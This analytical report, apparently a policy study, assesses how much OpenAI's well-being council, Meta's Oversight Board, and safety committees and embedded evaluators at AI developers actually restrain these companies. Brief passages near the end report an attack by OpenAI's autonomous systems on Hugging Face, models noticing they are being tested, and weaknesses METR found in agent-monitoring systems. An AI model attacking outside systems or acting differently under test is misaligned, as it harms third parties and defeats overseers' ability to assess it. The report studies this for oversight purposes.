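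The council had been public for only a few hours when Altman announced the adult mode. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report, adds that Altman had given his staff no warning and that the timing frustrated people inside the company. He had also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. The staff's surprise is some evidence against a coordinated plan to use the council as cover for the announcement. It is unclear whether anyone had mentioned erotica to the council members at their first meeting.

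OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December, then postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026. It made that change before the January briefing, so the January objection cannot have caused the delay.

At the briefing, the members objected mainly that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways around the age restriction. One member referred to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it meant to proceed despite their concerns, so it looked likely to overrule them.

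The planned feature was narrower than Altman's post might have suggested. At launch it would have produced erotic text but no erotic images, voice or video. An OpenAI spokesperson described the content as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Advisers might win a restriction like this in private, but nobody has publicly credited the council with it.

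In early March OpenAI postponed the launch again, without setting a new date. It told the press that it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", and acknowledged that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay. It still insisted that adult mode was coming. Later that month the Wall Street Journal made the advisers' objection public. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company told the newspaper that it would do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding anything about the product.

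The objection therefore passes the first two checks for influence. It came before the shelving, and people at OpenAI knew about it, though press accounts do not establish whether Altman heard it directly. It had no visible effect on the plan for roughly two months. If the advisers persuaded anybody in January, that person either lacked the authority to stop the project or did not use it right away.

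### The other pressures on OpenAI

Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from two newspaper reports. The Decoder and Engadget articles about the January meeting both rely on the Wall Street Journal. Articles about the shelving rely on the Financial Times, which cited anonymous sources, according to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*. Several articles repeating the same claim about investors therefore count as one piece of evidence.

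| Possible cause | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers | All objected in January | Press report that identifies no individual speaker |
| Staff | Some thought the feature harmful or contrary to OpenAI's mission | Mostly anonymous |
| Investors | Some saw little profit for the risk to OpenAI's reputation | Two anonymous people |
| Age checks | About 12 per cent of minors passed as adults at one point | Press report; OpenAI defended its system publicly |
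| Training | Models produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out | Anonymous for the details; OpenAI acknowledged technical problems |
| Retreat from side projects | OpenAI closed its video app Sora the same week | Public for Sora; OpenAI also cited priorities when it delayed adult mode |

Heise online wrote that criticism from investors and internal resistance were reportedly decisive. That may be accurate, but it could also reflect which people were willing to talk. Anonymous sources who speak to reporters tend to know one part of a decision best. Someone close to the investors, for example, would have heard a lot about money and perhaps nothing about a council meeting in January.

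Staff raised some of the same concerns as the advisers. They worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and people neglecting their real relationships. One person, who had reportedly left the company partly over the plans, told the Financial Times that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family". An executive who had criticised adult mode lost her job in January. The company told her it was for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. There is no public evidence that her criticism led to the dismissal. Because the staff and the council made overlapping arguments, it is hard to tell whose arguments managers eventually accepted.

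The age checks were a more concrete obstacle. OpenAI planned to rely largely on age prediction, which estimates a user's age from signals such as language and activity, instead of asking everyone for identification. At one point the system misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that would have made about 12 million of them eligible for erotic chats. The Next Web reports an error rate of about 10 per cent across all users, which may be a different measurement.

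OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Even if true, neither point helped the case for launching, because an error rate of just 1 per cent would have let a million teenagers through. The company could have reduced these errors by treating all users of uncertain age as minors, but then more adults would have had to prove their age, which age prediction was supposed to spare them. The errors were one of the two problems the advisers had raised, and OpenAI's own tests would have revealed them anyway.

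OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers also found it difficult to reverse this reliably. When they trained the models on material that included sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality. Such problems normally delay a product rather than end it, but each month of delay adds to the cost and makes it harder to defend a feature that investors already thought would bring in little money.

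As part of its retreat from side projects, OpenAI shut down Sora in the same week and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney as a result. Sora had used a great deal of computing power for the revenue it earned, and there are no reports that the well-being council had objected to it. OpenAI was evidently willing to drop a prominent consumer product for commercial reasons alone, which makes it easier to believe that it would have dropped adult mode for such reasons too. The comparison is imperfect because generating text takes far less computing power than generating video, so saving computing power was a weaker reason to cancel erotic chats.

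By March, OpenAI also faced pressure from at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, and it had just named lawsuits among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. A California court had combined some of the mental health cases into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to file more.

The lawsuits may also have given the January objection more force than it had in the meeting. If OpenAI had launched adult mode and another user had died, the family's lawyers could have argued that the company's own experts had warned it of this. Even an investor who didn't care about psychologists' views on erotica would care about that legal risk. The advisers may therefore have influenced the decision through the investors, in which case it makes little sense to ask which of the two was responsible.

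OpenAI's promise of research also makes it somewhat more likely that the council influenced the decision. The company could have blamed its age checks or repeated that it had higher priorities, but it named emotional attachment, one of the council's two main objections. A company that had listened to its advisers would be likely to give this reason, but so would one that was worried about money and wanted to sound responsible. The staff had also raised similar concerns. The statement is therefore much weaker evidence than an internal memo would be.

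### How much credit the objection deserves

An invented example shows how to turn judgements like these into an estimate. Suppose advisers object at 100 companies in OpenAI's position in January 2026, and 80 of the companies later shelve the product. Without the objections, 60 would have shelved it. If an objection never makes a company more determined to launch, those 60 are all among the 80, and the other 20 shelved the product only because of the objection.

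share of shelvings that needed the objection = (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 25 per cent

In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, the company would have shelved the product anyway. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate what proportion of lung cancers among smokers would not have occurred without smoking. If p is the chance of shelving with the objection and q the chance without it, the share of shelvings attributable to the objection is (p − q) ÷ p.

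The result depends heavily on the inputs.

| Chance of shelving without the objection | Chance with it | Share of shelvings that needed it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 25% |
| 30% | 80% | 63% |
| 75% | 80% | 6% |
| 60% | 95% | 37% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% |

Much of the disagreement about adult mode is about the first column, where people can choose different figures even if they agree on everything that happened. Somebody who thinks investors had all but killed the product will choose a figure near 75 per cent and give the council almost no credit. Somebody who thinks Altman would have pushed through the technical problems for the sake of growth might choose 30 per cent and conclude that the objection was probably needed.

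In the last row, the company nearly always ignores its advisers. Their objection raises the chance that it shelves the product from 5% to 10%. When the company does shelve the product, there is an even chance that it would have gone ahead without the objection. A board can therefore deserve credit for a particular decision even if it is a poor safeguard in general.

The assumption that objections never backfire may be wrong. Altman defended his October announcement by writing that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world", and a chief executive who thinks this way might become more determined to launch when a panel disapproves. If 5 of the 60 companies that would have shelved the product without an objection launch it out of irritation when their advisers object, only 55 would have shelved it either way. The other 25 of the 80 shelvings, or 31 per cent, needed the objection.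 The formula therefore gives a minimum when some companies react like this. With these inputs, the true share cannot exceed 50 per cent, because only 40 of the 100 companies would have launched if nobody had objected.

The objection's estimated effect also depends on the date considered. If OpenAI had a 30 per cent chance of shelving adult mode by the end of March without the objection and a 60 per cent chance with it, half of that 60 per cent chance would be due to the objection. By December, other pressures might have raised the chances to 75 and 80 per cent, reducing the objection's share to 6 per cent. The earlier decision would still matter if the alternative was several months of erotic chats with a faulty age check.

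This calculation covers only the effect of the advisers' objection, but having a council could also make a company more willing to announce such products. In the invented example, if OpenAI had a 90 per cent chance of announcing adult mode with the council in place, and a fifth of announced products launched after the advisers objected, the overall chance of a launch would be 18 per cent. Without a council, two-fifths of announced products would launch, so the overall chance would be the same only if the chance of an announcement were 45 per cent. On these figures, the council would have had to double the chance of an announcement to cancel out its later benefit. That seems unlikely, given that Altman surprised even his own staff.

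Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the real inputs with much confidence. There are good reasons to put a high figure on the chance that OpenAI would have shelved adult mode without the objection, since the launch had already slipped once before January, the age checks didn't work well enough, and the company was closing other consumer products. But OpenAI knew about at least some of these problems in January and still told its advisers that it would go ahead, and in early March it was still promising to launch. Something led it to shelve the feature in the following weeks, and the publication of the advisers' warning was one of the few things known to have changed.

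It seems most plausible that the objection helped bring the decision forward, but that OpenAI would probably have shelved the feature at some point in 2026 without it. Knowing when investors complained would help test this. If they complained in February, newspaper coverage of the council could not have prompted them, because it had not yet appeared. The council would deserve much more credit if they complained in the last two weeks of March and quoted the "suicide coach" remark.

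### Six names and no launch date

The council's membership appears to have changed after the announcement. A copy of OpenAI's page stored in June 2026 is still dated 14 October 2025, but it lists six people and omits Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford without explanation. Their absence does not show that they resigned, let alone over adult mode. They may have left for another job or for lack of time, or the page may be wrong.

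Engadget still referred to eight members in March, but its reporter could have taken that number from the original announcement. It is therefore uncertain whether all eight were still serving in January, or how many attended the briefing at which the council was unanimous. OpenAI could have avoided the confusion by adding a dated note to the page whenever a member left. A reader new to the page would assume that the company announced six members in October.

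By early September 2026, adult mode had been shelved for a little over five months. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported on 6 September that OpenAI had set no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. On the scale of effects, the shelving remains an indefinite delay, although OpenAI had discussed cancelling the project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

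Meanwhile, OpenAI was working on one of the obstacles, age checks. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that on 18 August the company began to roll out a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers and to enrol young users automatically. A system that reliably separates teenagers from adults would protect teenagers whether or not adult mode ever appears. It would also remove one of the strongest practical arguments against launching adult mode, but it would not address the advisers' concern about emotional dependence. If OpenAI then launched adult mode without publishing the research it promised, the need for age checks would look like the real reason for the delay. The case for the council's influence would be much stronger if OpenAI waited for the research and dropped the feature because of the results.

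## Binding rulings and counted recommendations at Meta's Oversight Board

OpenAI's well-being council could object to adult mode but could not stop it. Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts funded by Meta, can overrule the company, but only on decisions about particular content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It does not decide whether Meta releases an AI model or any other product. This report includes the Board because it is the best-documented case of a technology company giving outsiders binding power, and because the Board and Meta both publish figures on how much of the Board's advice Meta takes.

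### Where the Board and its money came from

In 2018 Facebook (now Meta) faced widespread anger over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which millions of users' details were shared without their consent. Critics also blamed it for failing to control hate speech in Myanmar, and users complained that it removed legitimate political posts under vague rules. Facebook announced the Oversight Board that year, and the Board issued its first decisions in January 2021, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years.

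Meta had selfish reasons too. According to *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, a December 2025 assessment by the technology newsletter Platformer, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saw the Board as a shield against heavy regulation. Kate Klonick, a law professor who chronicled the Board's development, told the newsletter that for a while Zuckerberg also thought it was the right thing to do.

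Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take money back if it dislikes a ruling. Members serve fixed terms, which gives them some protection if they vote against the company. But the Board depends on Meta to top up the trust every few years. Klonick thinks this makes members less willing to push back, since for many of them the job is "a very nice paycheck".

### What Meta has to obey

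Users who disagree with Meta's decision about a post can appeal to the Board after exhausting the company's own appeals process, and Meta can also refer cases. Board members choose a small number of cases, invite public comments, and consider whether Meta's decision fitted the company's policies, values and human rights commitments. They can order Meta to remove a post, restore it, or put a warning screen over it. Meta must comply unless doing so could break the law (Oversight Board, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world*, 2024). The Board says Meta has met this obligation.

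According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Of the 65, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses its decision on a post after Board members have selected the case. These summary decisions are good evidence that the Board affects individual posts, because Meta's ordinary appeals process had normally failed to correct the mistake and the company reversed itself only once outsiders were about to examine it.

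The rulings have a tiny effect compared with the billions of posts people share each day. Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, told Platformer that it had always been "a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on single posts mean much by themselves. Their small effect also helps explain why Meta obeys them, since it loses almost nothing by restoring one post but could lose a great deal from a binding veto over a product launch.

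The Board's rulings are binding, but its recommendations about Meta's rules and their enforcement are advisory. Meta must reply to them publicly within 60 days, but it can refuse. Because a recommendation can affect millions of posts, the stakes are higher than in the rulings. On policy, the Board's members are in much the same position as Axon's former advisers, except that Meta has to answer them in public.

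### Three-quarters of what?

The Board states in its five-year review that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. The table in the Board's annual report shows a much less favourable record as of 18 August 2025.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
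| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports implementation, or says it already does this, without publishing proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

These rows add up to 315, but the same report gives a total of 317. The first four make up 77 per cent, while its summary says 74. Those discrepancies are minor compared with the problem of calling recommendations "implemented". Published information supports full or partial implementation of only 107 recommendations, or 34 per cent. Adding every case in which Meta offered no proof raises the share to 49 per cent. The December review's figure of 75 per cent would be literally true only if Meta had finished nearly all of the 89 recommendations in progress within about four months.

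Meta's own figure is higher and its test is looser.

| Source | Rate | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, annual report | 74% of 317 | Implemented, in progress, or work Meta says it already does |
| Oversight Board, five-year review | 75% of more than 300 | Described simply as implemented |
| Oversight Board, homepage in September 2026 | 60% of more than 250 | Implemented or in progress; apparently an old figure |
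| Meta, to the end of 2025 | 80% of 326 | Committed to implementing, or to exploring whether it is feasible |

The last figure comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). About six months earlier, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* had reported 81 per cent of 309 recommendations under the same rule. A promise to explore feasibility has some value, but the rule counts a recommendation as soon as the company starts exploring, which can go on for years.

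Meta also closes recommendations without meeting the Board's criteria for completing them. In 2024 the Board asked Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a discontinued tool for tracking popular posts, access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. The Board would consider this done when Meta supplied a complete list of the former users and showed that at least 75 per cent of them had got access in time. In its appendix on the second half of 2025, Meta described a new application portal, declined to share the list on privacy grounds, and marked the recommendation "Complete", though it labelled its commitment "Implementing in Part". Privacy may be a fair reason to withhold names, but Meta could have published the waiting times without them.

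The Board keeps its own count and asks Meta for proof, but both organisations benefit from a high number because the Board needs to justify its existence and Meta wants to look accountable. Outside assessments are less favourable. Asked to grade the Board after five years, Klonick reluctantly gave it a C, though she still thought the project worth doing. She said it gave campaigners and governments a transparent way to raise complaints, whereas previously they had needed to know somebody at Facebook.

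### Forty candidates, not sixty

Even an accurate implementation rate would overstate a board's influence. Suppose a board makes 100 recommendations and its company counts 60 as implemented. If 20 of those describe work already under way, the board could have prompted at most 40 changes. The company might have made some of those 40 anyway, so the number that depended on the board could be far lower.

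The subtraction can't be done with Meta's real figures because the Board's table combines recommendations that Meta says it has carried out with those it says it was already following. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 47 belong to each group. The Board may also have influenced some of the work Meta was already doing, since Meta knows which cases the members have selected and can anticipate their criticism.

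A simple count also treats trivial and major changes as equal. A board might make 40 recommendations, of which 38 would correct the wording of help pages and two would stop the company from wrongly deleting a million posts a year. If the company adopted only the 38, the board's success rate would be 95 per cent. Adopting only the other two would do far more for users, but the rate would be 5 per cent. Judging boards by this rate gives members a reason to ask for small changes, or for changes the company already plans to make.

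The number of recommendations is somewhat arbitrary too. The cross-check programme gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. A single Board opinion on it contained 32 recommendations, about a tenth of the Board's total. If the members had combined these into eight longer ones, the overall rate would have been different with no change to the programme.

The Board has begun to measure how its recommendations affect users, which is better than counting recommendations. Meta used to remove posts that put the Arabic word "shaheed" (loosely, "martyr") near the name of a person it had designated as dangerous. The word led to more removals than any other. The Board objected that people often use it without praising violence, and Meta relaxed the rule. The Board's data team then used 31,498 posts to compare March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025. It found that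 the daily number of posts that contained the word and drew more than 50,000 views had risen by 19.5 per cent.

That is a substantial change to what people can say, but it counts as one recommendation or a handful. The measurement is imperfect because use of the word depends on news from the Middle East, which differed between the two periods, and the team reported no comparison group. But Meta had been deleting large numbers of these posts, so the new rule probably caused at least some of the increase.

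### The altered video of President Biden

The Board's best-known recommendation on AI came from a case about a video edited without AI. Someone had looped a clip of Joe Biden with his adult granddaughter so that he appeared to be touching her chest, and a caption called him "a sick pedophile". Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Oversight Board Case of Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) summarises the case.

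Meta had left the video up. Its manipulated media policy covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said. This one fell outside the policy because it used ordinary editing and showed Biden doing something he had not done. On 5 February 2024 the Board upheld Meta's decision but called the policy "incoherent, lacking in persuasive justification", as Axios' *Oversight board urges Meta to revise its policy on manipulated media* (2024) reported.

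The Board recommended that the policy cover audio as well as video, and actions as well as speech, regardless of how the fake was made. It also recommended that Meta stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule and label it as significantly altered instead. The binding ruling changed nothing because the video was already up, so any influence the Board had came through its recommendations, which Meta was free to ignore.

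Meta agreed to carry out all three of the Board's recommendations, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, and began adding labels in May 2024. Over 29 days that October, users saw more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. They clicked for more information on about 1.7 per cent of the items on Facebook and 3.9 per cent on Instagram. A label can warn people who never click on it, but the figures don't show whether the labels made anyone less likely to believe a fake.

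The timing fits the Board's claim that it caused these changes, and they closely match its advice. But Meta was also under other pressure to label AI content. In July 2023 it had joined six other companies in promising the White House to develop ways to mark AI-generated material. Elections were due in dozens of countries in 2024. A week after the ruling, Media Matters, an American group that monitors the press, attacked the policy in Mathes's *The Oversight Board is right, Meta's manipulated media policy is woefully insufficient* (2024).

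On 6 February 2024, the day after the Board's ruling, Meta announced plans to label AI images made with other companies' tools. It must have been preparing them for some time, which weakens the case that the ruling prompted them. The Board had taken up the Biden case in 2023, so the prospect of criticism could have encouraged Meta, but the White House promise and the elections would probably have led it to adopt some kind of AI label anyway.

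Meta's decision to stop removing fakes that broke no other rule is better evidence of the Board's influence. The Board had asked for this change, while people alarmed by deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of real people) were hardly asking Meta to remove fewer of them. Meta may have welcomed the advice, since labels cause fewer arguments about censorship than removals do. On the scale of effects, the outcome is an added safeguard combined with a loosened restriction.

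An "AI info" label is also an odd response to the original complaint. The Biden video was a "cheap fake" that needed only ordinary editing software, so a system that looks for signs of AI could easily miss a similar video.

By September 2026 the Board was calling Meta's rules for deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). It ruled that Meta must remove two deepfakes from Facebook, one imitating a Scottish councillor and the other a Muslim campaigner, and it made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). One was that Meta prioritise AI content when users report it.

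The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) explains that the Board had the councillor's video removed because it contained hate speech against refugees. This is consistent with the Board's 2024 position that being fake is not enough to justify removal. Meta had promised to implement the 2024 advice in full, but two and a half years later the Board found the resulting rules seriously inadequate. An implementation rate cannot capture this, because a recommendation still counts as implemented even after changes in the technology have made it out of date.

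### January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced the largest change to its moderation since the Board began work. It replaced its American programme of paying outside organisations to check facts with Community Notes, in which users add context to one another's posts. It dropped rules against calling gay people mentally ill and against describing women as "household objects or property". It also stopped scanning proactively for less severe violations and focused its automated systems on violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. Zuckerberg said the old system had made "too many mistakes", but Meta gave no examples or error rates, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

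According to Platformer, the announcement "blindsided" the Board. Meta had acted much as Axon did with its school drone, and the Board could not stop it with a ruling, because its binding power covers posts and not the rules that apply to them. Meta had a strong motive to move fast because Donald Trump was about to return to the presidency, and Platformer describes the changes as an attempt to win his administration's favour.

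The Board initially welcomed the news that Meta would revise its approach to fact-checking. Members may have been sincere, since many of their rulings had restored posts that Meta wrongly removed, and they had criticised its automated systems for years. But they also depended on Meta's money, and it is impossible to tell from a public statement which mattered more.

In April 2025 the Board was harsher, saying Meta had replaced fact-checking "hastily", according to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* (2025). It made 17 recommendations about the overhaul. But in two closely watched cases over anti-trans posts, a divided Board agreed with Meta's decision to leave the posts up.

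In one recommendation, the Board asked Meta to keep comparing Community Notes with professional fact-checking on speed, accuracy and volume when false information threatened public safety. It also asked Meta to publish the results and update the Board every six months. At the end of 2025 Meta still listed its commitment as "Assessing Feasibility". That status qualifies the recommendation for the company's 80 per cent, even though Meta had not committed to making the comparison.

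Before taking Community Notes abroad, Meta asked the Board for a formal opinion on which factors to weigh. The Board accepted the request in November 2025, and its opinion was critical. CNET's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board Over Expanding Community Notes* (2026) reported in March that the notes did not appear to be an effective substitute for the fact-checkers.

In September 2026 Meta nevertheless planned to test them in 16 Latin American countries. The Board saw benefits for free expression but warned of risks, according to FinanzNachrichten.de (2026). A test is more cautious than a worldwide launch, and the Board may deserve some credit for that. But Meta had asked for advice on how to expand internationally, so it probably already intended to go in stages.

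Meta has been more hesitant in Europe. In a report on its European services, updated in June 2026, Meta (2026) wrote that it was still evaluating how its existing practices fitted with the January 2025 announcement. European regulators' power to fine large platforms heavily probably explains the delay better than anything the Board recommended.

### Less money and a wider remit

Meta gave the Board $130 million at its launch and another $150 million in 2022, according to a summary in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, *Meta commits additional $13M to keep Oversight Board running through 2028* (2026). The Board's annual report describes the next payment as a $30 million contribution in 2024 to fund its work through 2027, but Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) describes it as a commitment of at least $30 million a year for three years.

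In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had significantly cut the Board's funding that year, planned further cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. The sources also said Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. Meta and the Board were reportedly considering a split in which the trust would set up a new body to serve other platforms.

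A month later the Board announced that Meta had added enough money to keep it running through 2028. Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the company would also keep referring difficult cases. The Board did not disclose the amount, but if the $13 million in the newsletter's headline is right, it is less than half of what Reuters said Meta had promised for a single year. The announcement is consistent with the earlier story, since operations can continue to 2028 on a smaller budget and then end. An irrevocable trust protects the Board from punishment for a particular ruling, but Meta can still let the money run out.

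The Board took on more work while its budget shrank. It reviewed Meta's decision to disable an account for the first time, and in June 2026 said the case raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). It has also become more willing to comment on matters outside its cases. Carozza told Platformer in 2025 that behaving like a court had "constrained" the members. In October 2026 the co-chairs issued a statement on how Meta had handled Brazil's elections and the Instagram account of "No Kings", an American protest movement (Oversight Board, 2026).

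Most of the Oversight Board's binding work on AI still concerns what users post. In the second half of 2025 it ruled for the first time on a fake celebrity endorsement made with AI, and in 2026 it overturned Meta's decision on an AI-generated sexualised video, a case listed in the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. It has also published a non-binding report on whether language models stifle political speech.

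The Board's power does not extend to Meta's own chatbots. In 2025 the press revealed that the company's policies had let its bots engage in "sensual" role-play with children. By that December the Board had not responded publicly, and Carozza agreed that there was "a lot more room" for it to speak about such issues. Meta could extend the Board's power to its bots by letting users appeal against individual replies, much as they now can with posts. Meta would still control the launch of a bot and the rules it follows.

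In October 2026 the Board addressed AI developers directly in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). It had hoped from the start that other social media platforms would adopt its model, but none had by the end of 2025, even though doing so would have meant giving up only the final decision on individual posts. An AI developer that let outsiders decide on releases would be giving up much more.

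## Stronger forms of outside scrutiny at AI developers

AI developers sometimes appoint outside advisers for reasons largely unrelated to restraint. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. Its eleven members included two former senators, a former acting secretary of defence and a former deputy director of the CIA. Anthropic wanted them to help it "identify and develop high-impact applications" in areas from cybersecurity to intelligence analysis (Anthropic, 2025). The company already had a $200 million partnership with the Defense Department, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as a way for Anthropic to secure its place in a lucrative market.

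Reviewing releases is not part of the council's announced role, so its members can do their job well without ever objecting to a product, though they may still warn Anthropic about a dangerous use. Anthropic later refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, and it is not publicly known whether the council supported that refusal, opposed it or had no part in it.

OpenAI's mathematics advisory group, formed in September 2026, guides how the company reviews and communicates its mathematical results. The group might persuade OpenAI to delay an announcement until specialists have checked a proof, which would save other mathematicians some wasted work, but this would not delay the release of a model. The number of outside councils a company has is therefore a poor measure of how much outsiders restrain it.

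### Power inside the company

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has much more formal authority than its well-being council, which could only object to adult mode. OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review OpenAI's safety practices. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that it became an independent board committee that September, chaired by Zico Kolter. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that it could delay a model's launch over safety concerns. OpenAI (2025) describes it as overseeing major model releases.

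OpenAI would also find this committee harder to sideline than an advisory board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for letting OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, considers the most important to be that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security. On paper, this removes the most obvious reason for a director to allow a profitable but risky launch.

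There is no public record of the committee delaying, restricting or cancelling a release. Press reports about the shelved adult mode mention advisers, staff, investors and technical problems, but no decision by this committee. The committee may have acted privately, or managers may have avoided proposing anything it would block.

The lack of a public example is therefore only weak evidence that the committee is passive. Its formal powers aren't evidence either way, because a passive committee would have the same powers as a vigilant one.

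Anthropic relies on a different body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, according to an October 2026 Fortune article. A single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost all other matters.

The trust influences releases indirectly, by choosing the directors who supervise executives, and the executives decide what to launch. Replacing directors would probably take too long to stop a launch planned for next month. Over several years, though, the trust could make a large difference by choosing directors who ask harder questions. No public document shows that the trust has changed a release, but outsiders would struggle to trace any particular release back to its choice of directors.

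In August 2025 Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, belonged to both the trust and the council that looks for government uses of Claude. He was helping to find new uses for Anthropic's models and to choose the directors who might have to refuse those uses. This doesn't show that he favoured sales over safety, and his knowledge of defence could make him better at spotting risks.

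### Why assessors moved in

An embedded assessor is an outside organisation that works inside a developer, examines its models or safety practices, and reports on them. Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a developer's own staff may use a model for months before release, and it can cause harm during that time. Much of the risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which a test of the model alone cannot reveal. Models may also notice that they are being tested.

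Apollo, which tests AI models for scheming against their developers, stands to gain work if companies accept this argument, but recent events support the argument. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Apollo, the problem arose so early in development that no test of a finished model could have caught it. A committee that can delay launches would have had the same difficulty, because no launch was under way.

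The attack and a run of similar incidents increased the pressure on developers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded assessors "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive this access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) puts their number at six. The METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

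METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may then tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing the information. Few advisory boards have had terms this good, though DeepMind Health's reviewers came close.

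METR was already working at Anthropic before the announcement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there from 12 August and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If AI speeds up the building of its successors, developers may have less time to notice and correct safety problems.

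METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day in November. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If an ordinary adviser had made such a finding, a company might well have kept it private. But METR published it nearly four months after 15 July, so publication could not have affected how Anthropic handled those models in July.

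An earlier review by METR had a clearer effect. It examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the evidence did not adequately support one of the report's conclusions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had already discussed. On the scale of effects, this counts as changed wording, but it matters more than most such changes because other people use the report to judge whether the model is safe.

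METR has also looked for weaknesses in the systems that developers use to monitor their AI agents. It spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems in early 2026 and three weeks testing OpenAI's later that year, the second time with an employee of Redwood Research. It reported new vulnerabilities in both companies' systems. If the companies fixed them, each fix would count as an added safeguard and could protect people even when no release was due.

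### What Anthropic would not show Parliament

METR's reports on Anthropic also show that a company can withhold a lot even without a veto. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers know METR's conclusions and that evidence is missing, but they can't check much of the reasoning.

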